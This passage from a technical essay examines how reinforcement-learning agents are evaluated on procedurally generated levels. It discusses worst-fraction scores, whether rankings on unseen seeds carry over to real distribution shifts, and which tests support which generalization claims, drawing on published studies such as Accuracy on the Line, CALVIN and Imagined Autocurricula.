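Common summary statistics can hide these levels. Yuan and colleagues report that their agents had an interquartile mean of 96.4% on the test mazes, which is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results. They also report an optimality gap of 17.2%, which is the average shortfall from a perfect score across all results. If both figures summarize the same solve rates, the worst quarter must have averaged about 40%. The strongest competing method had an interquartile mean of 80.8% and a gap of 29.9%,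 so its worst quarter probably averaged even less.

An agent's worst-fraction score is its average success on the fraction f of the generator's levels where it does worst. This is also the lowest average success the agent could have under any distribution that makes no level more than 1/f times as likely as the generator does. The most damaging such distribution makes those worst levels 1/f times as likely and excludes the rest, since probabilities must sum to 1.

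This improves on the earlier bound for mild shifts. An agent that averages 87.2% on a generator's levels will average at least 48.8% on any distribution that makes no level more than four times as likely as the generator does. The exact minimum is the agent's average success rate on the quarter of the generator's levels where it does worst, which could be anywhere from 48.8% to 87.2%. Two agents with the same overall average could therefore perform very differently under such a shift.

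Very rare failures can still go unnoticed. If an agent fails only on levels with a trap that appears in 0.1% of them, it still succeeds on 99.6% of the worst quarter of levels. It succeeds on 90% of the worst 1%, which makes the failure much easier to notice. But the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled levels is just 20 levels, so using a smaller fraction requires a larger sample.

Gilewicz and colleagues use the worst quarter of levels in their robot experiments and show that chance can distort the score. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of success on every level and attempts each one four times. It will fail all four attempts on about 6% of levels and succeed only once on another 25%. The levels that appear to be the worst quarter will then have an average success rate of about 19%, even though all the levels are equally hard.

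To avoid this, Gilewicz and colleagues run two separate sets of four episodes on each level. They use one set to find the worst levels and the other to score them, then swap the sets and average the two scores. In the example, this would give the correct answer of 50%. When levels really differ in difficulty, the corrected score tends to be slightly too high, because chance still puts some easier levels in the worst group and leaves out some harder ones. More episodes per level would reduce this error.

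The score is also of little use when agents fail on most levels. For three of the five robots in Gilewicz and colleagues' experiments, no training method solved more than 5% of the random terrains at full difficulty. The average on the worst quarter can't be higher than the overall average, so every method would score close to zero on those robots. A researcher would need easier levels to tell the methods apart.

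The choice of generator still matters, whatever fraction the researcher reports. The worst quarter of randomly built grid levels are unusually difficult arrangements of scattered walls. A million randomly built levels would almost certainly not include Labyrinth or anything much like it.

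## Whether scores on unseen seeds predict scores under a real shift

Researchers mostly use generated levels to compare methods, and for that they only need to rank the methods correctly. The best defence of same-generator tests is that the method with the higher score on unseen seeds is also likely to score higher under a shift, even though the tests do not measure how well it will do there. If the ranking usually stays the same on wider mazes, hand-made levels and levels with moved coins, a researcher can choose between methods without running those tests.

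The definitions don't guarantee that scores on unseen seeds predict scores under a real shift. If R_p(A) is greater than R_p(B), R_q(A) may still be smaller than R_q(B). The defence therefore depends on experiments that score many methods on both kinds of test, and most of these experiments come from supervised learning.

### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence is from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution and on images from a different one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Before plotting, they stretched both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On these axes, the points often fell close to a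 straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy).

For example, with a = −0.5 and b = 1, original accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would fall to about 78%, 87% and 97% under the shift. The models' ranking would stay the same, as it does for any positive b.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 meaning exactly:

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
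| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the same line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under a shift. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same line as neural networks. If reinforcement learning worked this way, almost anything that raised scores on unseen seeds would also raise scores under a shift.

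*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies on the original and new images fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other do too. Researchers can therefore check for a linear relationship without labels for the new images. This check is less useful for games, where the simulator calculates the reward on any level a researcher can build.

### Equal scores that come apart

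The relationship fails badly on one of the medical datasets that Miller and colleagues tried. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model type's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

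Language models provide a similar case. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites a study in which copies of BERT, an early language model, were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random training seeds. They scored about the same on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a test designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. The paper also lists cases where models that did better on the original test did worse on the shifted one.

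*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to produce this reversal. Shortcut features can contribute because models tend to rely on them more than on the complex features they should use.

Scores on unseen seeds and scores under a real shift should rise together when training methods differ mainly in a skill that both tests require. They can diverge when methods differ in which shared property of the training levels their agents rely on. In CoinRun, for example, a method that makes agents better at jumping should raise their scores wherever the coin is, while a method that teaches agents to head for the coin instead of the right-hand end would raise scores only on levels with moved coins.

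Most of the shifts with R² near 1 were also fairly mild. Fog obscures a photograph, but a cat in fog still looks somewhat like a cat. Moving the coin breaks a pattern that held in every training level, so this shift is more like HANS, where learned shortcuts fail.

### Ten methods on six control tasks

Reinforcement learning has much less evidence of this kind. The most useful comparison comes from Packer and colleagues' 2018 experiments on tasks with adjustable physics. Besides A2C, PPO and EPOpt, they tested RL², which tries to learn how to adapt to each environment while playing. They ran most methods with both a feed-forward network and a recurrent one, which has a memory. This gives ten combinations, each with a success rate on fresh draws from the training ranges and an extrapolation score.

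Averaged over the six tasks, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95, both calculated from the published averages. These correlations support the defence less strongly than they appear to, because they come largely from the huge differences between methods. Success rates on fresh draws ranged from 8% to 85%, and a method that barely learned a task would be unlikely to do well on a harder version of it.

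Only four combinations succeeded on more than half of the fresh draws, with rates between 70% and 86%. Among these four, the rank correlation is 0.4. Randomly ordering their extrapolation scores would give a correlation at least this high with probability 9/24. Four combinations are too few to show that the relationship disappears among the good ones, but they provide little evidence that it holds.

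The results for single tasks show where the order changes. In the table, "FF" is the feed-forward network and "RC" the recurrent one:

| Task | Best on fresh draws | Its rank on extrapolation | Best on extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | A2C, RC (73.5%) | 1st | A2C, RC (67.9%) |
| Pole balancing | Three tied (100%) | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | A2C, FF (93.6%) |
| Mountain car | EPOpt-PPO, FF (84.9%) | 4th | PPO, FF (90.2%) |
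| Pendulum | A2C, RC (99.96%) | 3rd | A2C, FF (90.3%) |
| Two-legged robot | EPOpt-PPO, FF (99.3%) | 1st | EPOpt-PPO, FF (53.4%) |
| One-legged robot | EPOpt-PPO, FF (80.8%) | 1st | EPOpt-PPO, FF (21.4%) |
| Average of all six | EPOpt-PPO, FF (85.2%) | 3rd | A2C, FF (63.7%) |

In pole balancing, pendulum and mountain car, the best methods scored within a percentage point of each other on fresh draws, so that test could not distinguish them. On extrapolation, the three methods that had led on pendulum scored 79.6%, 81.8% and 90.3%. But on the one-legged robot, EPOpt-PPO succeeded about twice as often as any rival on fresh draws, and it kept its lead on extrapolation. A large lead on fresh draws may therefore help predict which method extrapolates best, but a small lead near the maximum score is a poor guide.

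Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two columns of scores partly describe different agents. The extrapolation score includes results from agents trained on one fixed setting. On mountain car, for instance, EPOpt-A2C with a recurrent network succeeded on 62% of fresh draws but had an extrapolation score of zero. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so a single zero result makes the whole score zero. When trained on the fixed setting, the method never succeeded even on that setting, so its score probably reflects failed training on the default car rather than failure to handle a shift.

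Packer and colleagues also chose each method's settings, such as its learning rate, by testing on the same version of the task used for training. This would have eliminated any setting that lowered scores there but helped under a shift before the methods were compared. To find out whether such settings exist, a researcher would have to keep all the trained agents, including the mediocre ones, and score each with and without the shift, as Miller and colleagues did with classifiers.

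### Different shifts, different orders

Scores on unseen seeds rank agents in one order, so they can't match the rankings under several shifts if those rankings differ. In the Atari experiments, PPO did better than IMPALA in the original Pong but worse when the opponent sometimes stood still. In Bowling, PPO stayed ahead after the pins moved. The original scores come from the same unaltered games the agents trained on, not from unseen seeds, but the results show that one alteration can reverse a ranking that another preserves.

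*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more systematic experiment with PPO, A2C and DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. After 250 episodes, the experimenters changed one component of the environment or of how the agent acts, then ran 150 more. When the starting states changed, DQN's and A2C's scores both dropped, but A2C's largely recovered while DQN's stayed much lower. When the observations changed, PPO declined less than the other two. The paper concludes that an agent's response depends on the combination of method and changed component. The results seem to mix robustness with further learning, since some agents recovered after the change, and there were only five runs per condition.

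The clearest recent evidence comes from robots that learned by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five instructions in a row. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. For three policies, the researchers first drew new sequences of instructions from the official generator, then separately drew new block positions from the training range:

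| Policy | Change in tasks completed (out of 5) with new positions |
|---|---|
| X-VLA | −1.03 |
| GR-1 | −0.75 |
| RoboFlamingo | −0.50 |

New sequences changed the averages by at most 0.11. A researcher who repeated the test with only new sequences would conclude that the scores were reliable and miss the much larger drops. The block positions could all have occurred in training, so the test was not out-of-distribution with respect to the blocks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drops to methods overfitting to the benchmark, and they found larger drops for later policies. The drops also differ by up to 0.53 tasks, so two policies whose official scores are closer than that could swap ranks.

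On another benchmark, SimplerEnv, several changes to a block-stacking task affected policies differently. Swapping which block should go on top hurt the two lower-scoring policies most. Raising the target block onto a support caused sharp drops for the two higher-scoring ones. Predicting from the official scores which policies would cope with a change would therefore require knowing the change in advance.

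A ranking also has to reflect real differences between methods before it can carry over. Jiang and colleagues checked published claims of a new best score and found that the reported averages were enough to prove an improvement for only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, the most widely used of the benchmarks. The other improvements may be genuine, but the published averages can't establish that. Procgen papers that compare methods over a few training runs have the same problem.

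### What recent papers claim

Keshari calls the generalization gap "the field's headline transfer metric", but notes that earlier Procgen protocols were designed largely for ranking. The original benchmark and a 2020 competition averaged many episodes to get a stable leaderboard. That is a reasonable goal for a competition, and the competition's ranking holds for the levels it used, but researchers go wrong when they treat the ranking as evidence about different kinds of levels.

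Several recent papers keep their claims close to what they tested. Chen and colleagues claim competitive performance and more stable training on Procgen, not robustness to a shift. The captions in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* label its returns as scores on training levels. *DiscoGen* describes procedural generation as a way to train agents that generalize over a distribution of levels instead of fitting the particular levels they saw. Unseen seeds can test almost exactly this, provided the distribution is the one that supplied the training levels.

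Other papers define generalization more broadly than they test it. Moulin and colleagues define generalizability as an agent's ability to perform on environments "different from the ones they have been trained on", which covers new seeds, new physics and new rules. They train their CoinRun agents on 20 levels and test them on 500 others, and they train each MiniGrid agent on a single level and test it on 1,000. They then train a second network to predict an agent's average reward on the new levels from the agent's weights, and use its predictions to improve training. This may well help agents learn from few levels. But the second network has learned to predict scores on unseen seeds, so its predictions should be no better than those scores as evidence of how agents will score when the coin is moved.

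Much of the confusion comes from the word "environment", which in some papers means a game such as CoinRun and in others a single level of that game. So "generalizes to unseen environments" can mean that an agent plays games it has never seen, or that it plays level 5,000 of a game after training on levels 0 to 199.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by stating what changes between training and testing. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for heating and cooling control with 6,000 generated buildings and four kinds of test. The first keeps the building the same but changes the reward, for example by adding a penalty for energy use. The second gives an agent that controlled only air flow in training control of air temperature as well, so it must choose 10 actions instead of 5. The third varies the building's climate, size and insulation, and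 the fourth moves the agent to buildings with different sensors and controls.

These labels describe what kind of success a score represents, but readers can't tell from a label alone whether a test is out of distribution. If Taboga and colleagues divided the generated buildings at random, their test of new climates and insulation is a same-generator test. New climates would be out of distribution only if the researchers had kept them out of training.

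More careful statistics would not fix an overly broad claim. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, point out that recommended reliability measures do not assume that agents will meet out-of-distribution observations. They propose introducing shifts during testing and tracking the agent's performance over time. An average over the whole test can hide a drop in performance after the shift.

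### Matching the claim to the test

A researcher can make any of the following claims about an agent or a training method. Each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent did more than memorize its training levels | Unseen seeds, compared with random play on the same levels |
| It averages a certain score on the generator's levels | Unseen seeds, with enough levels for a stated margin of error |
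| Method A learns more from few levels than method B | Unseen seeds, after several training runs of each method on equal numbers of levels |
| The agent handles the generator's rare or difficult levels | Levels selected for a rare feature, or the worst fraction of a large sample |
| It pursues the intended goal | Levels that break a property shared by the training levels, such as the coin's position |
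| It can combine familiar features in new ways | Combinations of values left out of training, when each value occurred separately |
| It handles values outside the training range | Held-out values, with a second agent trained on them to show how hard they are |
| It handles levels from other sources | Levels made by people or by another generator, and not used to develop the method |
| Method A beats method B under a certain shift | Both methods on levels with that shift |
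| The agent copes with new rules | Tasks with a rule absent from all training tasks, which the agent can read or discover |

The table has no rows for "robust" or "generalizes out of distribution" because neither phrase identifies a shift. Specifying the shift, as in "robust to walls up to 35% denser than in training", makes the claim testable.

An agent that passes one of these tests may fail another, for example by coping with a new rule but failing on a wider maze. The results on mazes with different starting points show that a hundredfold increase in size can be easier for a network than a small change it wasn't trained on.

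### Agents trained in an imagined game

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for applying the table because it reports a clear improvement and describes it in both narrow and broad terms. For their method, IMAC, the researchers collected a million timesteps of play per game from 200 Procgen levels, including expert, mediocre and random play. They used these recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions. The agent then practised only inside the world model, in imagined episodes that started from recorded images. A curriculum chose which starting images to repeat, favouring those from which the agent seemed to have the most to learn.

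The researchers tested the agents on real Procgen levels from outside the 200. They compared IMAC with six established methods that also learn from recordings, using three training runs. These are the average returns in three of the seven games, alongside Keshari's figures for random play:

| Game | Best established method | IMAC | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 6.20 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 5.61 | 1.17 |
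| Heist | 2.10 | 2.91 | 3.15 |

The results support the claim that IMAC beats the six other methods on unseen levels. It had the highest average score in all seven games, and its lead over the next best method was always larger than the two methods' standard deviations combined. However, Güzel and colleagues report a 35% advantage for IMAC over the best established method in Maze, while their scores of 5.41 and 4.32 imply 25%.

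In Miner, IMAC's agents scored nearly five times as high as random play on new levels, so they had clearly learned more than the layouts of 200 levels. In Heist, there is no good evidence that they learned skills useful on new levels. IMAC's reported score there is 38% higher than the best rival's but slightly below random play. The random scores come from different evaluation code, so IMAC may in fact be slightly better than random play in Heist.

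The abstract also describes agents that generalize to "novel task variations" and transfer to "held-out environments". The introduction refers more precisely to unseen levels from the same environment, and in that sense the abstract's phrases are accurate for most of the games. The experiments provide no evidence of generalization to different goals, physics or rules, because the test levels came from the same Procgen generators as the 200 recorded levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was still at the far right.

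The experiment includes one real shift, from the imagined game to the real one. The world model's images and predictions contain errors that the real game does not, and the agents still played the real game well enough to beat their rivals. This supports the claim that an agent can train entirely inside a learned model and then use what it learned in the real game. The test also changes the levels, so a low score could come from either change. Scoring the agents on the real versions of the 200 recorded levels would separate the two effects.

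Güzel and colleagues also say they believe future work on larger world models could lead to generally capable agents. Testing this would require at least a game or a rule that is missing from the recordings.
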